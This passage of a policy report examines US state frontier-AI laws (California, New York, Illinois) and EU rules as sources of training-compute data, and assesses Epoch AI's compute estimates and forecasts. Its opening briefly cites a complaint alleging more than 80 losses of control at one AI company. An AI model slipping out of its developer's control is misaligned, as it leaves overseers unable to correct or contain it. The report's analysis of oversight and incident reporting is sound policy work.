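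Cal OES could turn the incident report into a simple trend series by giving the number of incidents each year and the share that involved internal use. But the first count may well be zero or close to it. A legislator could then have one official document that records no critical incidents in 2026 and another, Bonta's complaint, that mentions more than 80 losses of control at a single company. The documents would be compatible because they count different things.

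If the legislature widens the definition, as the Governor of California recommends, the count will jump even if models behave no worse. Cal OES could avoid confusion by publishing counts under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

The law creates two further problems for the series. First, the yearly report covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report, so a backlog could move incidents from one year to the next. Second, members of the public can also submit reports, and Cal OES may decide which of these to review, so the number could rise because the office had hired more staff. Publishing the date of each incident, or at least the quarter, would solve most of this.

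Second, Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A company that chose this option might report only to the federal government, and California's total could then omit its incidents. To keep its data complete, the state would need an agreement to receive copies of those reports.

Anonymity also limits how much detail Cal OES can report. There are so few frontier developers that describing a July cyberattack on a platform for sharing AI models would identify the company to anyone who follows the news. Cal OES will probably have to choose between using broad categories and giving details that reveal who was involved.

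### The yearly review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature would have to amend the law to change them.

The department must aim for definitions that follow the frontier of AI development, which could mean raising the compute threshold as models grow. If four developers' best models used 1.5 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26, 8 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a new threshold of 10^27 would leave only the largest in the data. As BIS could have done, the state could keep the old threshold for a short report, in this case the seven basic fields, and apply the new one to risk assessments.

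The department must also consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can verify who meets them. The current threshold does well on the first two, since a developer can estimate a model's compute in advance, but outsiders can't check whether a model passed 10^26 FLOP without a figure from its developer or a reliable independent estimate. The department could therefore recommend that developers publish their training compute to make the law's definition verifiable, without having to argue that the state needs the number for forecasting.

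## New York's RAISE Act and the state laws after California's

New York has copied most of California's law and added a register of the largest developers. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, are the same as SB 53's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York's public reports therefore don't have to state training compute either.

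The legislature passed a rather different bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity" and had already agreed on changes with legislators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster notes.

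### A register of developers and their owners

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. It must identify the company, every name it does business under, its headquarters and New York offices, its main owners, and three people officials can contact. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes hands or any of the information changes materially.

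The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such register and the EU has not yet published its list of models, so New York may produce the first official count of large frontier developers. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, the law will probably cover a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

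A change in that count could easily mislead a forecaster. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and its revenue is $400 million that year and $700 million in 2027. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so the company would first have to file, and would join the list, in 2028, two years after the training run. A company that has trained one such model also remains a frontier developer even if it never trains another, so the count will rise more readily than it falls.

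The list could give earlier warning about companies that already meet the revenue threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute, so its name could appear on the list months before the model is released. But the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company might argue that it has no such model until the training run passes that point.

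The RAISE Act applies to foreign companies, which BIS's 2024 proposal left out. A Chinese developer that met both thresholds and offered its model to New Yorkers would be legally required to file, though it might not comply.

Private developers must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The first filings could therefore reach back to about the start of 2022 and show which investors had bought into several developers. But the act doesn't require developers to report the size of each stake, so officials couldn't calculate how concentrated ownership was. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. If a private developer went public, most of its listed owners could disappear from its next filing without having sold any shares.

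It is unclear how much of this the public will see. The office only has to publish its list. It must leave contact details out of that list, which suggests that it may publish the rest.

### What the new office could ask for

The disclosure statement doesn't have to include how many models a company has trained or how much compute it used, but the office has two ways to get those figures.

One source of data is the statement itself, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Officials could require companies to report how many frontier models they have and the training compute of the largest. Because companies must renew the statement after a material change, officials would get new figures more often than every two years. A developer that finished a training run three times as large as its last would arguably have to file again.

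The other is the office's power to make rules, including new reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could use this power to require companies to disclose their compute in their transparency reports. The act's examples of such requirements are information about the aftermath of incidents, plans for sharing that information, and sending safety frameworks to the office, so a company could object that compute is a different kind of information. The office could answer, as California's officials could, that outsiders need the figure to check which models the law covers.

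Confidentiality would be a bigger problem. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from New York's public-records law, but it does not exempt disclosure statements. Companies would probably oppose adding a line on compute to these statements unless they were sure that the state's general protection for trade secrets covered it.

The fee could also produce data. Large developers pay for the office's work in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Equal shares would produce no data about the companies. If the office set the shares in proportion to revenue or training compute, it would have to collect those figures, although a fee based on compute would give developers a reason to report as little compute as they could.

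The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), had apparently not published any draft rules by early December 2026. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

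A large developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus its unpaid fees. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company on the register. The attorney general can seek far larger penalties from a developer that fails to submit a required document. Enforcement still depends on knowing that a company has passed 10^26 operations in training a model. If the public has never seen the model, the best source may be an employee. Spangler reports that the attorney general's office has publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers.

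### Incident reports within 72 hours

New York defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, and its reporting form has the same four fields. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California judged below its reporting threshold, would probably have fallen outside New York's definition too.

The main difference is that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. The shorter deadline helps officials respond, but it adds little to an annual count. It could also make the count less accurate, because some companies will have to report before they finish investigating, and the act allows but does not require them to amend a report later. DIGIT would need to remove the reports that turned out not to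 qualify.

New York also has more control than California over the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Both states expect a summary every three months, but in New York a company needs DIGIT's agreement to follow a different schedule. DIGIT can share the summaries with other government bodies. A company that reports incidents under an approved federal standard must send DIGIT a copy at the same time, which closes a gap that could affect California's totals.

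From January 2028, DIGIT must write an annual report with anonymized incident totals and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could therefore include combined compute figures, if the office collects any. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), by the local radio station WRFA, describes the report as public, but the act only requires DIGIT to send it to the governor and certain legislators.

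### The cost threshold that lawmakers dropped

The 2025 bill defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. The bill also covered models made by distillation if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary.

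The two main tests were close, by a rough calculation. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 2.8 × 10^18 operations an hour with 8-bit numbers, so 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs $70 million, or $140 million with 16-bit numbers. As computing became cheaper, a company could have trained larger models before reaching $100 million.

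The final act keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost tests with the revenue test. ML Strategies (2026), a consulting firm, calls this a narrowing. It does exclude some companies, but it can also bring others in, as these invented cases show:

| | Largest training run (FLOP) | Total spent on training compute | Annual revenue | Large under the 2025 bill? | Large under the final act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
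| Company A | 5 × 10^26 | $900 million | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Company B | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $50 million | Yes | No |
| Company C | 1.2 × 10^26 | $85 million | $3 billion | No | Yes |

A forecaster would most regret losing data on Company B, which spends heavily on training but has few customers, so outsiders have less evidence of what it is doing. It would still have to publish a basic transparency report when it released a model, but it wouldn't appear on the register or send DIGIT quarterly summaries.

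Cost figures would also help explain growth in compute. If the compute in the largest training run grows fivefold in a year while its cost triples, each dollar is buying about 1.7 times as many operations, and extra spending accounts for the rest. Forecasts need to separate the two because no company can keep tripling its spending for long. The 2025 bill used cost to decide which companies it covered but did not require them to report it. Still, companies near the threshold would have had to calculate the figure, and outsiders could have inferred that every large developer had spent more than $100 million.

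The loss of the $5 million test may matter more, because the test would have covered small models distilled from much larger ones. Under the final act, developers don't have to report a distilled model if its own training took less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act's main addition to the California and New York model is an annual audit by an independent third party.

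The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers' framework and audit duties start a year later. According to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, a company that qualifies as a large developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

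The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

These audits could give an outside auditor a reason to examine a company's calculation of its training compute, though they aren't designed to measure it. An auditor can't properly check a safety framework without knowing which models it applies to, and if Illinois follows the other two states, that depends on the models' training compute. The published version might include only a statement that the company had classified its models correctly, but even that would make a transparency report better evidence that a model had passed the threshold.

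Illinois is not known to require a separate report on models still in development, but its audits may cover some of them. California and New York require frameworks to address the risks of using models internally and the security of unreleased weights. If Illinois's frameworks also address these topics, auditors will need records about unreleased models, though companies would probably redact most of what the auditors wrote about them.

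### Matching the same report in several states

Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Together, their laws should cover a much larger share of developers, because a company that sells a model nationwide sells it in all three. The states will therefore receive many reports about the same models and events.

Public transparency reports are easy to combine, because a developer can use one system card to comply in both California and New York, and an analyst can count it once. Incident reports are harder. Suppose developers have five critical incidents in a year, four involving products sold nationwide and one involving a model that a company develops and uses only in California. California would count all five. New York would count four, because its law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least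 partly in the state. Adding the two totals would give nine incidents instead of five, and readers of the anonymized annual reports couldn't correct the error because they couldn't tell which incidents appeared in both.

Developers could give each incident a number and repeat it in every state's form. This would be simpler than having officials match the original reports by company and date, because two forms could give different dates for the same incident. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted about two and a half days. New York's form also doesn't have to include a field for the model's name. Developers could number models the same way, and New York's register could supply a standard name for each company. The states could then publish one total of distinct incidents alongside their own counts.

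New York can already share the reports it receives with "other governmental entities", which appears to include other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. The reports would remain exempt from New York's public-records law, but the receiving state would need its own exemption.

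A single federal report could remove the duplication. All three laws let companies meet some of their duties by following a federal standard that is roughly as strict or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress has not yet passed a law that could provide such a standard.

Without a federal standard, more states could pass similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that share core priorities with the three existing laws. Forecasters would gain little if another state collected the same forms, but if just one state required developers to include a compute figure in their public reports, forecasters could get that figure for every model the law covered.

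## Independent estimates compared with developers' own figures

None of the three state laws requires developers to publish their training compute, and the EU keeps the figures it collects confidential. Forecasters therefore work mostly with independent estimates, most of which come from Epoch AI. Its database covers more than 3,500 models, and Epoch AI usually adds major ones within two weeks of release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used annual survey, takes its data on models from this database. BIS also cited Epoch AI when it proposed its reporting rule. A systematic error in the database would affect much of the public literature.

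### Two calculations for one model

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the same two methods that the European Commission's guidelines set out for companies: counting operations and multiplying the number of chips by training time. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published the inputs for both.

The model has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the six-times rule gives:

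6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of use for H100 chips, which is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, the hardware method gives:

(1.11 × 10^11) × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is about 16% higher. An outsider who knew only that utilization is typically 30–50% would estimate between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported utilization of 38–43%, so a wrong guess about utilization doesn't fully explain the gap. The reported hours may include work that the six-times rule leaves out, such as repeating steps after a hardware failure.

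Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization. It assigns a margin of error to each record rather than to each method, using labels that represent 90% confidence intervals: within a factor of 3 in either direction for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". Either calculation for Llama would qualify as "Confident", even with an assumed utilization, and the two results differ by much less than a factor of 3.

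Each model gets a single label covering its compute, parameters and training data, based on whichever is most uncertain. A model with well-documented compute could still be labeled "Speculative" because nobody outside the company knows its parameter count.

Estimates of training compute quickly become less certain when inputs are missing. OpenAI disclosed that training gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is 6 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips used 8-bit numbers, or 3 × 10^24 if they used 16-bit numbers.

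Even the hardware figures for GPT-4 are second-hand. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% utilization, those chips could have performed between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the model, towards the bottom of that range.

The highest estimate in the range is less than twice the lowest, yet Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of an estimate that typically counts as "Speculative". The label makes sense because the calculation is only as accurate as the leak it relies on. If OpenAI used twice as many chips as the leak reported, every result in the range would be half the true value.

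### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes too little for either calculation, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve matches the model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests.

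Scores also depend on how well a company trains its models, which is the weakness of this method. A developer with better data and methods can reach the same score with less compute, so the method will overestimate that compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering. Forecasters most want to measure the leading models, but the method is least useful for these because most of them are now reasoning models.

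To test its accuracy, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated them from the rest. It removed the Llama 3 family as a group in one test, and its largest member alone in another:

| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
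| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven were too high, as one would expect if some developers train more efficiently than the curves assume, but seven cases are too few to prove it. All of these models have publicly available weights, so the test may be a poor guide to the method's accuracy on closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where it is most needed.

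Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely by method. In 2025, Epoch AI used the model's benchmark scores to estimate that OpenAI had trained it with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, those figures imply between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the low end is almost twice the score-based estimate, and the middle of the range is about four times as high.

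The difference between estimates matters legally as well as for forecasting. GPT-4.5's estimated training compute is below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, by one method and above it by the other. An outsider therefore could not tell with confidence whether a developer had wrongly failed to report such a model.

### How estimates compare with disclosed figures

The most convincing check on independent estimates would be for a leading developer to disclose a model's training compute after outsiders had estimated it. There is no known public case of this, so the estimates' error cannot be measured this way, and the available comparisons are weaker evidence.

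Meta published a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, exactly what the six-times rule gives. But Meta probably used a similar formula, so the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic. The hardware calculation is a better check because it uses different inputs, and its error was about 16%.

The start-up Inflection reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI calculated from its own GPT-4 estimate that Inflection-2.5 would have used only 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the weaker Inflection-2, so it recorded 1.0 × 10^25 for both. If that figure is right for Inflection-2.5, GPT-4 used about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 19% more than Epoch AI's estimate. This is weak evidence because Inflection may itself have relied on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

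Estimates for the leading closed models are therefore largely untested. The EU's AI Office could easily test them by comparing Epoch AI's estimates with the compute figures in companies' notices. It could then publish only the average error, provided there were enough models to keep any one company's figure secret.

### How many developers disclose their compute

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, up to about mid-2025. Its notes on each model show how little of this information comes directly from developers:

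| Main basis for the entry | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Total reported by the developer | 1 |
| Developer's comparison with GPT-4 | 1 |
| Parameters and training data | 7 |
| Chips and training time | 3 |
| Benchmark scores | 7 |
| Training cost | 2 |
| Several methods combined | 2 |
| Comparison with related models | 2 |
| No figure, but probably above 10^25 FLOP | 8 |

Inflection-2 is the only model with a reported total, so the disclosure rate is 3%, or 6% if Meta's total for Llama 3.1 405B also counts. Epoch AI also found 22 models that are probably, but not certainly, below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the number of models above it is uncertain too.

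The disclosure rate is higher in a broader sample. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) covers the flagship models of 13 companies. Only two of the companies (15%), IBM and Writer, disclosed the compute for the final training run, and neither was competing to build the largest models. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million.

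Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed the sizes of their models and training data, so outsiders could calculate the compute they used. That brings the number of companies with a known or calculable figure to five out of 13 (38%). Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI received no points on the index's nine questions about compute.

Wan and colleagues also found that the models with the highest estimated compute came from the most secretive developers. Voluntary disclosure therefore tends to leave out the largest models, unlike a reporting threshold, which leaves out small ones. An analyst who used only disclosed figures would underestimate compute at the frontier, and would also underestimate its growth if the leading companies became more secretive.

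Companies can also stop disclosing. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its flagship model in 2024 but gave no figure for its successor in 2025. Over the same period, the number of companies that prepared reports for the index fell from 14 to seven.

The 2026 data are no better. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed parameter counts, the size of their training data or training time for several of their largest models. It also states that American developers have not directly reported their models' training compute in recent years. IBM and Writer are exceptions, but developers appear to have disclosed this figure for almost none of the largest American models.

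This secrecy has already distorted the trend in parameter counts. Reported counts have stayed near a trillion for three years, but the companies with the most resource-intensive models have stopped reporting theirs. Stanford HAI warns that the real numbers have probably kept growing.

Some useful figures come from disclosures made for other reasons. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its total computing capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents grew faster, from 103,000 to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more work with the same power. These figures cover all of OpenAI's activities, so they don't show how much compute went into any one model.

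Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs. The listing documents didn't cover all of 2025, so Epoch AI used the most recent periods they reported. It matched each company's spending to models released a quarter later, as in its earlier estimate for OpenAI. Stock-market disclosure rules may turn out to be a useful source of audited figures, although these figures are in dollars rather than FLOP.

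### The latest estimate of growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, still estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months. Based on the trend among the five largest models, training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

Spending data suggest that this rate is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also finds that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. Combining these figures, the computing power that Anthropic buys would grow about 6 times a year, and OpenAI's about 4.5 times. But these budgets also pay for serving customers, so the calculation shows how much computing power the companies could afford, not how much they used for training.

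Epoch AI's recent estimates are harder to reconcile with fivefold annual growth in the compute used for the largest training runs. It estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. In July 2026, the largest training run it listed was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 3 would have brought the largest run to about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then, nine times the listed figure.

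Either the largest training runs stopped growing for a while or outsiders failed to identify the bigger ones. Some evidence supports a pause. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up the later stages of training. Transformer describes arguments that the pause had two temporary causes: companies ran short of chips, and researchers found cheaper ways to improve models.

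Larger runs may well also have taken place without enough public information for anyone to estimate them. Developers now disclose less, and the largest data centres could train a model of Grok 4's size in days. A government that received compute figures every quarter would know which explanation was right, while outsiders may need another year or more of releases to find out.

Whether a developer's use of compute is growing depends partly on what is counted. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 cover only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for all research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so its total use of compute could have grown even though its final run shrank. A reporting duty that covered only final runs would not capture any such growth.

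### Forecasts of how many models will cross the thresholds

Compute estimates also let researchers forecast how many models a reporting law will cover. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above various thresholds up to the end of 2028. These are their median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
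|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The numbers are cumulative, and each year adds more models than the last. By the end of 2028, about half of the models above the EU's threshold would also be above the American one.

The forecast begins with the world's total computing power for AI, which Kumar and Manning assume will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They got this rate by averaging the past growth of total training compute in Epoch AI's database, a factor of 6.3 a year, with a separate forecast of 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, and acknowledge that the weighting is subjective.

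They assign 40% of the total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90% of the compute, those in the next tenfold band about 9%, and so on. A simulation adds models to each band until the band's compute is used up. They ran it 1,000 times with different assumptions to produce the intervals.

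One influential assumption in the simulation is the share of all training compute that goes to the year's largest model, which varies between 5% and 50%. At most two models could be that size if the largest takes half of the compute, but there could be 20 if it takes 5%. The share of compute used for training is also very uncertain. Kumar and Manning cite another Epoch AI model in which it was 90% in 2024, more than double their own figure.

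As a check, Kumar and Manning had their model reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. They had used data from the same years to build the model, so this is not the strong evidence for the forecast that they consider it to be. The result for 2024 is a slightly better test. Their model estimated 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had supplied the actual size of that year's largest model.

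Later counts have so far been consistent with the forecast. Epoch AI had found about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and 33 by about mid-2025. At that pace, the total would have reached about 42 by the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 45. The rougher projection of more than 60 by the end of 2026, used earlier to judge how many notices the EU should have received, also falls within the forecast range.

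There is less evidence at 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning reported two models above that level in April 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also has two models estimated above it, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, so the April pair must have included a different model, whose estimate Epoch AI later lowered or withdrew. With only two models in the count, one revised estimate can change it by half.

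Epoch AI separately forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 24. The two forecasts are close, but they don't independently confirm each other because both rely on Epoch AI's data.

Kumar and Manning's counts don't predict how many models regulators will hear about, because some models will never be sold in the relevant country and the database leaves out many less prominent ones. They are more useful for planning, since they suggest that a fixed threshold will create far more work for regulators each year. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover any model whose compute is within a factor of ten of the largest model's so far. By their median estimates, it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator would need to know the largest model's compute to apply this threshold,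 which would be a good reason to require developers to report that figure.

### What more accurate data would be worth

A simple calculation shows how much a forecaster would gain from accurate reports. Suppose that training compute actually grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, and that an analyst has one figure for the frontier in each of eight successive quarters. Each figure contains an independent random error. The analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the figures and estimates the growth rate from its slope.

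The standard error of the slope is the standard deviation of the errors, also in logarithms, divided by a number that depends on how far apart the dates are. For eight quarterly points, that number is about 1.62. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3, the standard error is ln 3 ÷ 1.62, or 0.68. Converting back from logarithms, this is a factor of about 2 in either direction. The table compares this case with errors of 30%:

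| Error in each figure (one standard deviation) | Estimated annual growth (one standard error either way) | Implied growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.3 to 8.9 times | About 12 to 700 times |
| 30% | 3.8 to 5.3 times | About 55 to 150 times |

The estimate would fall within these ranges about two-thirds of the time. The true growth over three years would be 91-fold. With the larger errors, the analyst could hardly tell a marked slowdown from a marked acceleration, while the smaller errors would leave the estimate precise enough for many planning decisions.

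More data could make up for less accurate data, but collecting it would take years. With errors of a factor of 3, the analyst would need about 21 quarterly figures, covering five years, to match the precision of eight quarterly figures with 30% errors, which cover less than two years. A government that wants to detect a change in the trend cannot wait five years.

The comparison somewhat understates the accuracy of Epoch AI's best estimates. Its "Confident" label means that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate about 90% of the time, or a standard deviation of roughly a factor of 2. With errors of that size, the growth estimate would range from about 3.0 to 6.8 times a year. But many recent frontier models don't qualify for that label, and estimates labeled "Likely" or "Speculative" have much larger errors.

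Accurate reports would not remove all the uncertainty, because the frontier doesn't grow smoothly. If the largest run in each quarter also varied around the trend by a typical factor of 1.5, the range with 30% errors would widen to between 3.3 and 6.1 times a year. With errors of a factor of 3, it would be 2.2 to 9.3, so better data would still narrow the range a great deal.

An error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. An analyst who always assumed twice the true utilization, for example, would still get the right ratio between any two estimates. The same would be true of constant errors in companies' notices to the EU. Some of Epoch AI's errors probably cancel in this way, particularly for successive models from the same developer. Errors that change over time do distort the growth rate. If the compute needed to reach a given benchmark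 score halved each year, and an analyst ignored this when estimating compute from scores, growth of 4.5 times a year would look like growth of 9 times.

A constant error does affect estimates of the current level, and therefore of when AI developers will reach a given scale. At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, compute triples in about nine months, so a threefold error in the level shifts every predicted date by about nine months. For example, an analyst who believes that the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP would expect the first run of 10^28 FLOP in about 24 months. If the largest run actually used 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the first run of 10^28 FLOP would come in about 15 months.

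## How the reporting duties compare as sources of trend data

Accurate compute figures would make growth estimates much more precise, but none of the six main American and European arrangements was designed to supply them regularly. The table compares the arrangements on the six tests for a reporting duty. The last column lists the data that governments are publicly known to have received by December 2026.

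| Duty | Who reports | Quantities | How often | What counts as training compute | Who checks | Who sees the answers | Data received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, January 2024 | Companies BIS identified as building or planning large models | Training plans, clusters, test results | Once | Unknown, because BIS did not publish the questions | Nobody known | BIS and other agencies | All three kinds, from an unknown number of companies |
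| Proposed US rule, September 2024 | US persons above 10^26 operations, or 10^20 per second for clusters | Activities and six-month plans; figures only if BIS asked | Quarterly | Any training run, including fine-tuning | Nobody | BIS and other agencies | None; it never took effect |
| EU AI Act notices | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Compute, to two significant figures | Usually once per model | All stages, plus private artificial data | The Commission, if it demands records | The Commission; a public list of models is due | Probably some notices, number unknown |
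| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Release date and risk summaries, but no compute | At each release; internal-risk summaries quarterly | All stages the developer carries out | Nobody before publication | The public, except for confidential summaries | Number of summaries unknown |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a register of owners | As in California; register every two years | Same 10^26 threshold | Nobody before publication | As in California, plus a public list of developers | None known; it takes effect in January 2027 |
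| Voluntary US access | Companies that agree | Access to models; no compute figures required | When a company has a model to test | Not applicable | Officials, who run their own tests | Mostly officials | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

Only the EU's duty routinely produces a compute figure, and only the abandoned American rule had a fixed timetable for all its reports. Even an analyst with access to everything in the table would have trouble combining the sources, because they count different things.

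### Conflicting counting rules

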